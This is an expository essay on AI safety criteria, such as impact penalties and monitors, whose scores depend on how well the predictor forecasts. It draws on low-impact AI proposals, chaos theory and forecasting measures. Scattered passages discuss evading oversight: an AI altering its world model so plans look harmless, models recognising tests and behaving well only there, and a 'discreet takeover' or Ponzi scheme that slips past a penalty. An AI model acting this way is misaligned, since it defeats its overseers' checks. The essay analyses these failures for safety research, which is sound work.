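# Safety criteria that depend on the evaluator being uncertain or limited

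## Forecasts, uncertainty and the safety checks built on them

A safety criterion is a rule that scores or vetoes an AI system's actions or outputs to prevent harm. Many of the criteria that AI safety researchers have proposed can't be applied without a forecast, so they work differently depending on how good the forecast is. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) observe in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a very powerful AI told to make a few paperclips could seize the Earth's resources for paperclip production and still meet that goal. They propose adding what is in effect a second instruction, "change little else", written as a penalty on the AI's impact.

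No AI could follow that second instruction exactly, because running the machine warms the room and stirs the air, and those disturbances never fully stop spreading. Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election. Partly because of this, the voter picks Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but they would not count it as high impact, because many other small things could have swung such a close vote and nobody could have foreseen that this one would.

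So the instruction has to limit predictable change, which requires forecasting both the world with the AI at work and a baseline world for comparison. The baseline might be a world where the AI was never switched on, or one where it takes the null action (doing nothing). In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) break the problem into a default world, a measure of difference and a prediction model. They found little written about what happens when the prediction model itself changes.

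The predictor supplies the probabilities, and the evaluator uses them to apply the criterion. The evaluator may be the AI itself. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI calculates its own penalty from its own probabilities, so any gain in its foresight directly affects the penalty. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI scored by its own world model has an incentive to alter the model until its plans look harmless. The evaluator may also be a separate monitor, such as a second model that reads each plan and estimates its consequences, or a person who does the same using ordinary judgement. Either may foresee much less than the AI does, a difference called the knowledge gap.

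### Uncertainty that goes away and uncertainty that stays

A fifty-fifty forecast can reflect either a lack of knowledge or chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a Swahili word and a coin toss. Someone who speaks no Swahili should give equal odds that "kichwa" means head or tail, just as they would for a coin about to land. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, which means head, but not about the coin. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge, and the second aleatoric, from the Latin for dice.

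Computing can also remove uncertainty without any new data. The millionth digit of pi is a fixed fact, but a person without a computer can only guess it, with a one in ten chance of being right. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that the same data can look random or structured depending on the observer's computing power. The extreme case is a strong pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Anyone who has the seed can predict every digit, but without it, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the string from random digits.

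*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data need not make a predictor gradually more certain. In its construction, a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the outcome in one region, while outcomes in another region are fair coin flips regardless of the bit. A learner who sees only the second region is exactly as unsure of the bit after a billion cases as at the start, but one case from the first region reveals it. A predictor's ignorance can therefore persist through any amount of training and then vanish after a single observation, which is a problem for any safety criterion that relies on that ignorance lasting.

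Some uncertainty cannot be removed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the outcome of a coin toss irreducibly uncertain except to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the exact state of everything. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that quantum physics would prevent even the demon from predicting it. In their model of billiards, each collision magnifies the tiny quantum uncertainty in the balls' positions, and after about eight collisions that uncertainty determines which ball is hit next. For air molecules, it takes less than one collision. They trace the uncertainty of a coin toss to a timing error of about a millisecond in the tosser's nerves, which is enough to shift the coin by half a turn. They attribute this error to the random motion of molecules in water. These are estimates from simple models, and they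 offer the coin calculation only as a plausibility argument.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the predictor's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of objects that overlap heavily when a learner has one feature of each object, but separate cleanly when it has a second. The uncertainty that looked like chance came from a missing measurement. For most quantities that a safety criterion might use, nobody knows how much of today's uncertainty would remain with better instruments and more computing power.

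### Chaos

Because of chaos, much uncertainty remains in practice even where the underlying rules are exact. A chaotic system is deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same future. But the gap between two slightly different starting states grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A gap of size d grows to about d·exp(λt) after time t, where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the growth rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) illustrates exponential growth with pennies on a checkerboard. If each square holds one more penny than the last, the sixty-fourth square holds 64, but if each holds about 2.7 times as many as the last, it holds more than 10²⁷.

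When errors grow exponentially, halving the error in the starting measurements extends a forecast by only one doubling time. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model put the doubling time at five days, which led to the familiar idea that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this simple formula implies. In what meteorologists call the real butterfly effect, smaller errors grow faster because small-scale disturbances feed into larger ones, so each further gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before.

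Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched what had happened. Error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and in a subset of longer runs some skill lasted to 33 days. These hindcasts were fitted with knowledge of the outcome, so they show that starting conditions exist from which the model tracks the weather for a month, but not that anyone could find them in advance. Part of the gain also came from cancelling GraphCast's errors, since the same starting conditions cut error by at most 21 percent in a different model, Pangu-Weather. Still, the results make the two-week limit less certain, so any safety criterion that depends on it is less certain too.

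Bounded foresight is the general name for such a limit, on how precisely and how far ahead a predictor can forecast.

### Measuring forecasts

Suppose the paperclip AI buys steel. The baseline forecast gives a 50 percent probability that steel will cost more than 800 dollars a tonne at the end of the year. With the AI running, the forecast is 70 percent.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give the same event. Here it is 0.2. It can range from 0, when the forecasts agree on every event, to 1, when some event is certain under one forecast and impossible under the other.

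The surprise of a single forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, which Finzi and colleagues write as log 1/P. Suppose a predictor gives a 70 percent chance that a price will be above 800 dollars. Using natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.36 if the price is above 800 dollars and 1.20 if it is below. If the predictor had been 99 percent sure of the higher price, the surprise at the lower one would be 4.61. An event given probability zero is infinitely surprising if it happens.

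KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected extra surprise from using one forecast when another is true. For a true forecast P and a substitute Q, with probabilities p and q for each outcome, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p · ln(p/q).

If the true probability is 70 percent, a predictor that uses it has an average surprise of 0.611, while one that uses 50 percent averages 0.693. The KL divergence is the difference, about 0.082. Swapping the two forecasts gives 0.087, so KL divergence, unlike total variation, depends on their order. The two measures also differ at extreme probabilities. If the baseline had given the higher price one chance in a million, total variation would be 0.7 and KL divergence about 9.1. If the baseline probability were exactly zero, total variation would still be 0.7, but KL divergence would be infinite.

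Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so judging it takes a run of forecasts. If a predictor assigns an event a 70 percent probability on a hundred occasions, it is well calibrated at that level if the event happens on about seventy of them, but not if it happens on ninety. How unsure a predictor is and how well it matches the world are separate questions, because a predictor can be quite certain and quite wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that machine-learning researchers often conflate the two.

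### Coarse-graining

All of these numbers depend on which worlds count as different. Coarse-graining means treating worlds as the same if they agree on chosen variables. For example, a litre of air could be described by listing the positions of its roughly 10²² molecules, or by its pressure alone. If we coarse-grain by pressure, two litres of air with the same pressure count as one case, wherever their molecules are.

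How much difference an AI appears to make depends on which variables are compared. Switching it on changes the position of nearly every molecule in the room, compared with leaving it off, but the air pressure is the same to many decimal places. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest judging an AI by a very long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

A coarse forecast, one that leaves out detail, can still be accurate. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that nobody could predict an air molecule's path past its next collision, yet the pressure in a sealed jar is easy to forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the weather model Pangu-Weather that advance the weather in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and the one with one-hour steps for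 only 2.0. Shorter steps give errors more chances to accumulate, but the pattern also held in a small simulated system when the team varied which variables the model could see. Their explanation is that coarse training data omit the fast, small motions through which errors grow, while the model still learns the average effect of those motions on the large scales.

A coarsened predictor, one deliberately limited in precision, data or computing power, may therefore forecast some things better than its designers intended. It may also miss things they would want it to catch. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing detail is part of why AI weather models struggle with unprecedented extremes.

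### A toy model

A very small model is enough to work out what most criteria do as prediction improves. Take one forecast quantity, such as the price of steel itself. If the AI takes the null action, the forecast is a bell curve (a normal distribution) with centre m and width σ, the standard deviation, so that about 68 percent of the probability lies within σ of the centre. An action moves the centre by δ and leaves the width alone:

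- null action: Normal(m, σ²)
- action: Normal(m + δ, σ²)

For the paperclip AI, m might be 800 dollars, σ 40 dollars and δ 2 dollars, the effect of a modest order of steel.

Here σ stands for the predictor's foresight and δ for the size of the action's effect. Improving the predictor shrinks σ and leaves δ unchanged. If the two kinds of uncertainty are independent, σ² = r² + f², where r is the part that data or computing could remove and f is a floor that nothing removes. For anything that can be calculated from known facts, f is zero and a good enough predictor approaches certainty, but for a coin toss f may account for nearly all of σ. The same notation can express a knowledge gap between an AI and its monitor. For example, the AI might forecast the steel price with a σ of 1 dollar, while the monitor's σ is 40 dollars.

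The model is much simpler than real forecasting. Real forecasts cover many quantities at once, their distributions are often lopsided, and a better predictor would usually revise its estimate of δ as well as reduce σ.

Six kinds of safety criterion depend on forecasts in one way or another:

- Some impact penalties compare the forecast future under an action with the forecast future under the baseline, and charge the AI for the difference.
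- Other impact measures charge for how far an action moves the state of the world, or for the options it opens or closes.
- Surprise-based monitors raise an alarm when a system does something to which the predictor gave a low probability.
- Explanation checks test whether a behaviour that looks normal comes about in the normal way.
- Calibration checks grant or withdraw trust according to how well a system's stated probabilities match what happens.
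- Deference schemes keep an AI unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off.

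## How to tell whether a safety criterion relies on ignorance

We can test whether a criterion relies on its predictor's ignorance by improving the predictor, leaving the criterion unchanged, and checking whether the scores change. In the toy model, this means reducing σ while holding δ fixed. The AI's goal and options stay the same, as do the evaluator's rule and threshold.

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) proposes a broader check of whether a design still works, or at least fails gracefully, if the AI becomes more or less capable or if one of its parts outgrows another. To test for increases in capability, Garrabrant suggests imagining that the AI fully maximised whatever it is optimising for. That changes knowledge, skill and speed together, whereas improving only the predictor isolates the effect of knowledge.

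### Five results

Suppose a monitor scores plans from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above 0.5. With today's predictor, a harmless plan scores 0.1 and a dangerous one scores 0.9, so the monitor works. As the predictor improves, five things can happen:

- The scores saturate if both plans climb to 1, and the monitor then blocks everything. Impact penalties that compare two detailed forecasts tend to do this.
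- The scores vanish if both plans fall to 0, and the monitor then blocks nothing. An AI that earns credit for what it learns by asking people questions will earn none once it can predict every answer.
- The scores become undefined if the formula stops giving a finite number. Armstrong and Levinstein rejected KL divergence as an impact penalty for this reason. The forecast with the AI on and the forecast with it off each give zero probability to the other's starting point, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does.
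- The ranking inverts if the harmless plan ends up with the higher score. This could happen to a monitor that treats surprise as danger, if its predictor learns to expect an AI's bad habits. Good behaviour would then be the bigger surprise.
- The criterion improves if the harmless plan falls to 0 and the dangerous one climbs to 1. Garrabrant describes a system that predicts people and does only what the predicted people would approve of. If its predictions are poor, the errors can multiply until it pursues what looks like a random goal, but if they are perfect, it does only what those people would approve of.

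If a monitor can veto plans, vanishing scores are dangerous, while saturated scores are only a nuisance. In both cases, the scores no longer distinguish between plans. Inversion is harder to notice because the plans' scores stay well separated and the monitor seems to be working. When scores are undefined, the outcome depends on the software. If every plan has an infinite penalty, for example, the program has to break the tie, and its designers may never have thought about how.

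A criterion can also improve for a while and then fail. A slightly better predictor might let the monitor catch a dangerous plan it used to miss, while a much better one might push every plan over the threshold. So testing a criterion with current predictors and extrapolating the trend isn't enough.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for caution in a related setting. Canale fixed a safety target and measured how much extra training language models needed to reach it as they grew. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), the computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while the computing needed to correct risky dispositions that the models stated grew roughly as the square root of size. Both increased more steeply among the larger models.

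Canale proves that if a burden is the sum of several power laws, a curve fitted to small models will underestimate its growth in large ones. For example, in N^0.5 + 0.001·N^1.5, the second term is a hundredth of the first at N = 10, so a curve fitted there would miss it. At N = 10,000, the second term is ten times the first. A safety criterion could contain a similar hidden term, so it helps to work out the limit mathematically as well as run experiments. Canale's survey of earlier work also found that risks don't all change in the same direction as models grow. Calibration improved with model size, planted backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and results on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) were mixed.

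### Stated and silent dependence

If a designer states that a scheme needs ignorance, anyone who wants to use it can check whether that ignorance is present. Armstrong and Levinstein state this requirement for a scheme to deflect an asteroid. A laser could save the Earth, but aiming it requires an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. A single low-impact AI would not supply them, because saving the Earth is a very large impact.

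They therefore split the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice must give the correct x-coordinate, but its objective covers only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the right y-coordinate and the laser misses, so a correct x-coordinate has almost no effect, and Alice can give it while still counting as low impact. Bob gives the y-coordinate, and its objective covers only worlds in which Alice is off. In fact both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

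Alice could be 99.9 percent sure that Bob is on and still plan for the other 0.1 percent, because its goal gives no weight to the cases where Bob is on. This becomes a problem when Alice can observe Bob. Suppose both are robots, and Alice sees something that looks exactly like Bob cross the room. The assumption that Bob is off now fits only strange worlds, where somebody has built a duplicate or Alice's camera is faulty, and Alice has to plan for those. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the robots' behaviour would probably become undefined, and that they would probably stop acting as low-impact laser aimers. If Alice is completely certain that Bob is on, the probability of anything given that Bob is off becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

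They say that the scheme works only because neither AI knows that the other is on. *High Impact from Low Impact* (Armstrong, 2015), a blog version, states this assumption just as openly, and its readers challenged it directly. One pointed out that Alice would give some probability to the right y-coordinate arriving by another route. Another noticed that if the asteroid is going to hit, long-term consequences hardly matter, so a low-impact AI might start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, taking money only from people who wouldn't ask for it back before the impact.

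Armstrong's follow-up, *High Impact from Low Impact Continued*, describes a flaw that doesn't require the AIs to meet. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Armstrong's tentative repair is to require that a superintelligent observer could not tell from Alice's output that Bob's status mattered. But this observer must not already know which event Alice is making assumptions about, so the repair makes the criterion rely on ignorance in a second way.

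Armstrong and Levinstein are less explicit about their impact penalty on coarse variables. In a footnote, they remark that the AI's limitations make the approach easier. An AI that can't forecast a quantity precisely will give it similar probabilities whether or not the AI is on, which helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. Readers have to infer that this advantage would disappear if the AI were better at forecasting.

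Sometimes a safety criterion relies on ignorance without anyone having written that down. Developers test language models on the assumption that a model behaves the same way under test as in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail if the model picks up cues that it is in a test. The tests therefore rely on the model not knowing that it is being tested. If a dangerous model recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, its danger score would fall to that of a harmless model.

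Some evidence suggests that this ignorance is declining. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, and the probes generally did better on larger models. The Qwen models, which they left out of the main analysis, did not show this trend. A successful probe shows only that the information is inside the model, not that the model acts on it. But models' recognition of tests has already disrupted real testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

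### The Omni Test

One way to find a criterion's hidden dependence on an AI's limits is to imagine those limits removed. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can directly bring about any outcome. A design passes the Omni Test if the AI would stay aligned, or at least fail safely, under those conditions.

The full article on the website Arbital argues for such a demanding standard on the grounds that a failure in the extreme case exposes a general flaw. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. Its engineers would conclude that the program had a serious bug, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. A second, practical argument is that nobody can be very confident about what an advanced AI will fail to work out, so the safety of a design shouldn't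 depend on a guess about it.

Yudkowsky applies this test to a pause button. If programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press pause when they see one, they are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. A design that passes the test would have the AI detect the gain itself and wait for approval. Yudkowsky still sees a use for estimates of an AI's limits, but only in a second line of defence. For example, engineers might design an AI that doesn't want to send radio signals, then put its hardware in a metal cage that blocks them.

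The planets comparison is not quite fair, because planets might really line up, while no AI will ever know every fact. Any bridge would collapse under an infinite load, but engineers don't consider that a design flaw. They work out what load the bridge can bear and compare it with the traffic. If a criterion fails the Omni Test, we should likewise find out how much foresight it takes to break it and whether it breaks gradually or all at once. Garrabrant accepts that people may come to depend on systems that would fail at some levels of ability, but wants them to know that they are doing so.

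The Omni Test also increases knowledge and power together. Extra knowledge changes the scores of options the AI already has, while extra power gives it new options. Suppose the paperclip AI may buy at most ten tonnes of steel. If it learns to forecast the steel price perfectly, its options stay the same, but any penalty based on its forecasts may change completely. If it instead gains the power to buy every steelworks in the world, with no change in its foresight, the penalty has to work for plans that nobody considered when they set it.

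A design could fail the combined test because the AI has new options or because it knows more, and the remedies differ. For new options, Yudkowsky favours whitelisting, in which the AI may use only kinds of plan that people have approved. Whitelisting doesn't help when a penalty goes wrong on an approved plan because the forecasts became more accurate, so it is clearer to vary knowledge first, with power fixed, and then vary power as well where the two interact. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have a separate dispute about the knowledge gap, over whether a design must survive one of its parts becoming much smarter than another.

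### Chaos and the limits of prediction

If no predictor can come near omniscience, a criterion that fails only for an omniscient predictor may be safe. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) supports this objection with physics. It considers an intelligence with any amount of computing power and memory, but bound by the laws of nature. Such an intelligence would still have imprecise instruments and incompletely tested theories, and would face thermal noise and quantum uncertainty. Chaos magnifies the resulting errors, so more intelligence eventually hardly improves its predictions.

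AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. It estimates that small errors in chaotic networks of neurons multiply in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would diverge from the original within about a second. AI Impacts therefore dismisses stories in which a boxed AI says something that slightly alters a listener's tone of voice and sets off a planned chain of events that ends in catastrophe.

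In the case of the capricious voter and the apricots, if no intelligence could work out how a breakfast sways an election, an impact penalty that ignores unforeseeable effects would always ignore this one. In the toy model, this would mean that the floor f is so high that σ never gets small. Proponents of the argument acknowledge that it has limits, since the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and so is much human behaviour. Nobody has established how much of the brain's activity is chaotic in a way that affects what people do.

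A criterion can fail long before its predictor is certain. In the toy model, failure depends on the size of σ relative to δ. The steel order moves the price by 2 dollars, which barely changes the forecast when σ is 40. When σ is 0.5, the forecasts with and without the order overlap by less than 5 percent, even though the predictor is still wrong by more than half a dollar about a third of the time.

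Forecasting a single variable well can bring total variation close to 1, even if everything else is chaotic. Many variables are not chaotic on any timescale that matters to people. For example, AI Impacts estimates that errors in forecasting the slow churning of the Earth's mantle would take at least 100,000 years to multiply.

Estimates of the limit on prediction can also be too low. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. In hindcasts by Vonich and Hakim, forecasts of the height of a mid-level pressure surface stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. That was their best variable, and their model's grid was too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms. If forecasters ever gain that much skill in real time, they will probably gain it for large weather patterns first. A criterion could then fail for those patterns while thunderstorms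 remained as hard to predict as they are now.

Another reply is that an AI that acts on a chaotic system may need much less foresight than one that only watches it. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 1999) traces this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped in the early 1950s to control unstable systems with small pushes in the right places. In a 1985 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson called that a mistake, arguing that a small push to a chaotic system would only produce more chaos. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small pushes could control a chaotic system, and experiments soon confirmed their method.

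Their method uses the fact that a chaotic system contains many regular motions that it could follow but can't hold on to. The controller waits until the system wanders close to one of them, then nudges it back each time it starts to drift away. The logistic map, a textbook model of an insect population, shows how little this takes. If x is this year's population as a fraction of some maximum, next year's is p·x·(1 − x), where p is a growth rate. At p = 3.9 the population is chaotic, but one value, x = 0.7436, reproduces itself exactly. A population 0.001 above that value will be 0.0019 below it a year later, and the gap will go on nearly doubling every year while it is small. The size of the correction is

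δp = −(U/V)·δx,

where δx is the gap, U is how strongly next year's population responds to this year's, and V is how strongly it responds to p. Here the formula calls for raising p by about a quarter of one percent for a single year, which cuts the gap to less than 0.00001. The controller needs to forecast only one year ahead, and roughly at that.

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried a related approach on a simulated storm. Their controller had no access to the storm's true state. Once an hour for 72 hours, it used noisy hourly observations and one-hour forecasts to choose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. The storm weakened in every experiment except the one of six in which the controller could act in the fewest places. The removals were still substantial, equivalent to cutting evaporation at those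 locations by 25 to 50 percent. The controller also had the advantage of forecasting with the same model that generated the storm, so the result is far from a method for real cyclones.

The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) found something similar for decisions in general. In *Prediction*, they modelled a decision-maker who can adjust to a changing environment, and found that short-run forecasts can matter much more than long-run ones, even when adjusting is expensive. But readers of Heninger and Johnson's post pointed out that a controller that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it, and that an opponent who acts at random is hard to steer.

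While the contact lasts, though, steering can make the future more predictable. Without intervention, a cyclone's central pressure may be unpredictable three days ahead. If an AI corrects the pressure every hour, the best forecast is a value close to the AI's target, and σ is smaller because of the AI's actions. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to conclude that an AI can't have a foreseeable effect on a cyclone because nobody can forecast one three days ahead.

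## Impact measured as the difference between two forecasts

Armstrong first proposed penalising an AI for its predictable effects in two blog posts, in 2012 and 2013, then developed the idea with Levinstein. In the notation of their joint paper, the AI maximises

U = u − μR.

The first term, u, rewards doing the task, such as making paperclips. R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the penalty's weight. To calculate R, the AI forecasts the future twice, once given that it was switched on (X) and once given that it wasn't (¬X), and measures how much the forecasts differ.

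The reward needs a limit, or enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong caps the reward at a thousand paperclips. Taking over the world would then gain the AI almost nothing, so even a modest penalty should deter it.

### Twenty billion questions

The 2012 post describes a "master" AI whose only action is to write the program for a second, "disciple" AI. The program passes along a wire, where a random event either lets it through or erases it. The master forecasts the world in both cases and receives a penalty for the difference between the two forecasts.

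Comparing complete descriptions of the world wouldn't work. A complete description records whether the disciple is running, so any world that is likely in one case is practically impossible in the other. Armstrong therefore groups worlds by a huge list of measurements, such as every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and the pesticide used on strawberries. Armstrong and Levinstein call this "twenty billion questions". They write V_w for the full list of readings in world w, and suggest the penalty

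R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

For each possible list of readings, the AI works out how probable the list is with the AI on and with it off. R is the largest difference it finds between the two probabilities.

This penalty depends on how well the AI can tell the two futures apart, not on how much they differ. In the comments on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), a reader suggested that an AI might keep its penalty low by taking over the world discreetly. Armstrong replied that a discreet takeover would score as high as a blatant one, because the AI would be certain which world it was in. This answers the objection, but by the same logic, a trivial change that the AI can foresee with certainty also scores as high as a takeover.

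Armstrong and Levinstein also write that R has no upper bound. That can't be true of this version, because a difference between two probabilities never exceeds 1.

### Where the proposals rely on limited foresight

The 2013 post depends most explicitly on the AI's limited foresight. An AI builds a paperclip inside a box, and an hour after the start an antimatter bomb destroys the contents. A cloud of antimatter gas, moving chaotically around the box, scrambles any remaining traces. The penalty covers only the world from two hours after the start. To foresee how the paperclip affects that world, the AI would have to calculate the gas's motion exactly, so Armstrong's first assumption is that the AI "can't unravel chaos".

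If that is strictly true, building the paperclip has a penalty of zero. If the AI is a little smarter than expected, the penalty for this harmless plan rises above zero. Armstrong welcomed this as a security feature because it makes the AI more likely to do nothing.

The joint paper's footnote that "the AI's limitations make this approach easier" also applies, less obviously, to an example in the main text. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption from the measured variables because it would reveal whether the AI was on. They would accept the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is likely to be "lost in the noise". But the noise here is forecast error, which shrinks as the predictor improves.

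### The penalty in the toy model

The county's electricity demand fits the toy model well. Suppose running the AI adds 1 megawatt to that demand, so the centre of the forecast moves from m to m + δ, with δ = 1.

To calculate total variation, the first step is to find the event whose probability differs most between the two forecasts. The two bell curves have the same shape and cross halfway between their centres, at m + δ/2. Everywhere above that point, the curve for "on" is the higher one, so the event is "demand is above m + δ/2". Its probability is Φ(δ/2σ) with the AI on and 1 − Φ(δ/2σ) with it off, where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell curve with centre 0 and width 1 gives a value below z. Subtracting gives

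total variation = 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1.

*Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) derives the same formula in a lemma by adding up the gap between the curves.

For KL divergence, the logarithm of the ratio between the curves at a demand of x is (2δ(x − m) − δ²)/2σ². With the AI on, x − m averages δ, so

KL divergence = δ²/2σ².

A useful penalty has to separate harmless plans from dangerous ones, so the table also includes a plan with δ = 100, in which the AI secretly builds a factory that draws 100 megawatts.

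| Forecast error σ (megawatts) | Total variation, 1 MW | Total variation, 100 MW | KL divergence, 1 MW | KL divergence, 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.38 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.04 | nearly 1 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 1 | 50 | 500,000 |

With total variation, the penalty works best at σ = 10, where the harmless plan scores 0.04 and the factory almost 1. With a worse predictor, the factory would score lower. With a much better one, both plans score close to the maximum, and at σ = 0.1 their scores differ by less than one part in a million. Better forecasts therefore improve the penalty only up to a point. It works only when the forecast error is well above the effects that people want to allow and well below those they want to prevent.

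KL divergence doesn't saturate in this model. The factory always scores 10,000 times as high as the harmless plan. But both scores rise 10,000-fold when σ falls from 10 to 0.1, so a value of μ that allowed the harmless plan before will probably forbid it afterwards. Designers could shrink μ to match, but they would need to know how sharp the AI's forecasts had become, and a single μ can't compensate for thousands of variables whose forecasts improve at different rates.

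A penalty on county electricity may never saturate if part of the forecast error can't be removed. If people switch their kettles on and off so haphazardly that no predictor can get σ below 5 megawatts, the harmless plan's total variation never exceeds 0.08.

In *Low Impact*, another Arbital article, Yudkowsky worries that the penalty might saturate only after the designers have seen it work. During training, an AI may have a crude model of the world in which its actions affect only a few things, so the penalty separates good plans from bad ones. Later, the AI realises that everything it does affects everything else, and every plan gets the maximum penalty. By then, the AI might be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

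### More variables

Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, because an AI would find it hard to do serious damage without disturbing at least one of them. But more variables also make harmless plans easier to detect. If an action shifts n independent variables by δ each, and each has forecast error σ, the total variation across all of them is 2Φ(√n·δ/2σ) − 1. This effectively multiplies δ by √n, which is about 141,000 for twenty billion variables. An action that moved each variable by a hundred-thousandth of its forecast error would score 0.52, and one that moved each by a ten-thousandth would score almost 1.

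Real variables depend on one another, which could make this better or worse. When an action also changes the variables' variances and correlations, there is no known exact formula for total variation, even for Gaussians. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) gives upper and lower bounds instead.

The maximum-difference formula in the paper has the opposite problem, because it compares one complete list of readings at a time. Suppose a predictor is 99 percent sure of each of a thousand independent readings. The probability that all thousand are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. No list is more likely than that, so even a catastrophic plan can't score above 0.00004 unless it makes the world easier to predict. With twenty billion readings, the most likely list reaches a probability of one half only if the predictor expects to get fewer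 than one reading in 28 billion wrong. Taken literally, the formula would give scores near zero to nearly everything today's predictors could foresee, and would saturate for a nearly perfect predictor.

Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum might work. In his blog posts, Armstrong adds up the gaps over all the lists. This sum is twice the total variation, and it avoids the vanishing scores but not the saturation.

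Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest defining R as the largest change in expected value, between the two forecasts, of any utility function in a large set. In the toy model, the expected value of a utility that rises steadily with electricity demand changes by δ, whatever σ is, so a sharper forecast makes no difference. But the expected value of a utility that is 1 when demand is above m + δ/2 and 0 otherwise changes by exactly the total variation, so this change saturates too. Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to cover more or less everything people care about, which includes many things with sharp thresholds, such as who wins an election.

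### Undetectability

Armstrong and Levinstein also try defining low impact as leaving no trace. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and all of today's evidence can't settle whether they existed, they probably had very little impact. To apply this to an AI, they imagine an ideal predictor P with unlimited reasoning power, which examines a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. The penalty is

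R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|).

Here g is an event in that slice, b is background information from before the AI was switched on, and E′ is the real AI's estimate of what the ideal predictor would find. The penalty is zero if even the ideal predictor would expect the same future either way.

The position of the absolute value signs matters. In 2012, Armstrong warned that an AI should estimate the two probabilities separately and only then take the difference. Suppose an AI knows that its actions will move a hurricane, but not where. It would give Florida the same chance of a hurricane whether it is on or off, so the difference is zero. An ideal predictor might know that the hurricane hits Florida in one case and misses it in the other. The AI doesn't know which case is which, but it knows that the ideal predictor would find a large difference, so the undetectability penalty is large.

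This version can therefore saturate while the AI is still a poor forecaster, as long as the AI knows about the butterfly effect. The result depends on how much uncertainty would remain for an ideal predictor, which is the floor f in the toy model. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the penalty works only if the AI's traces really are lost, and that an unbounded predictor with all the data might always detect the AI.

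Their fallback is to give the ideal predictor a growing random sample of the data and record the proportion it needs before one hypothesis, "on" or "off", makes the data more than ten times as probable as the other does. A small sample would be enough to detect an AI that has remade the world. As printed, the formula sets R equal to that proportion, which would penalise an AI more for being harder to detect, so the scale has to be reversed before subtracting R from u.

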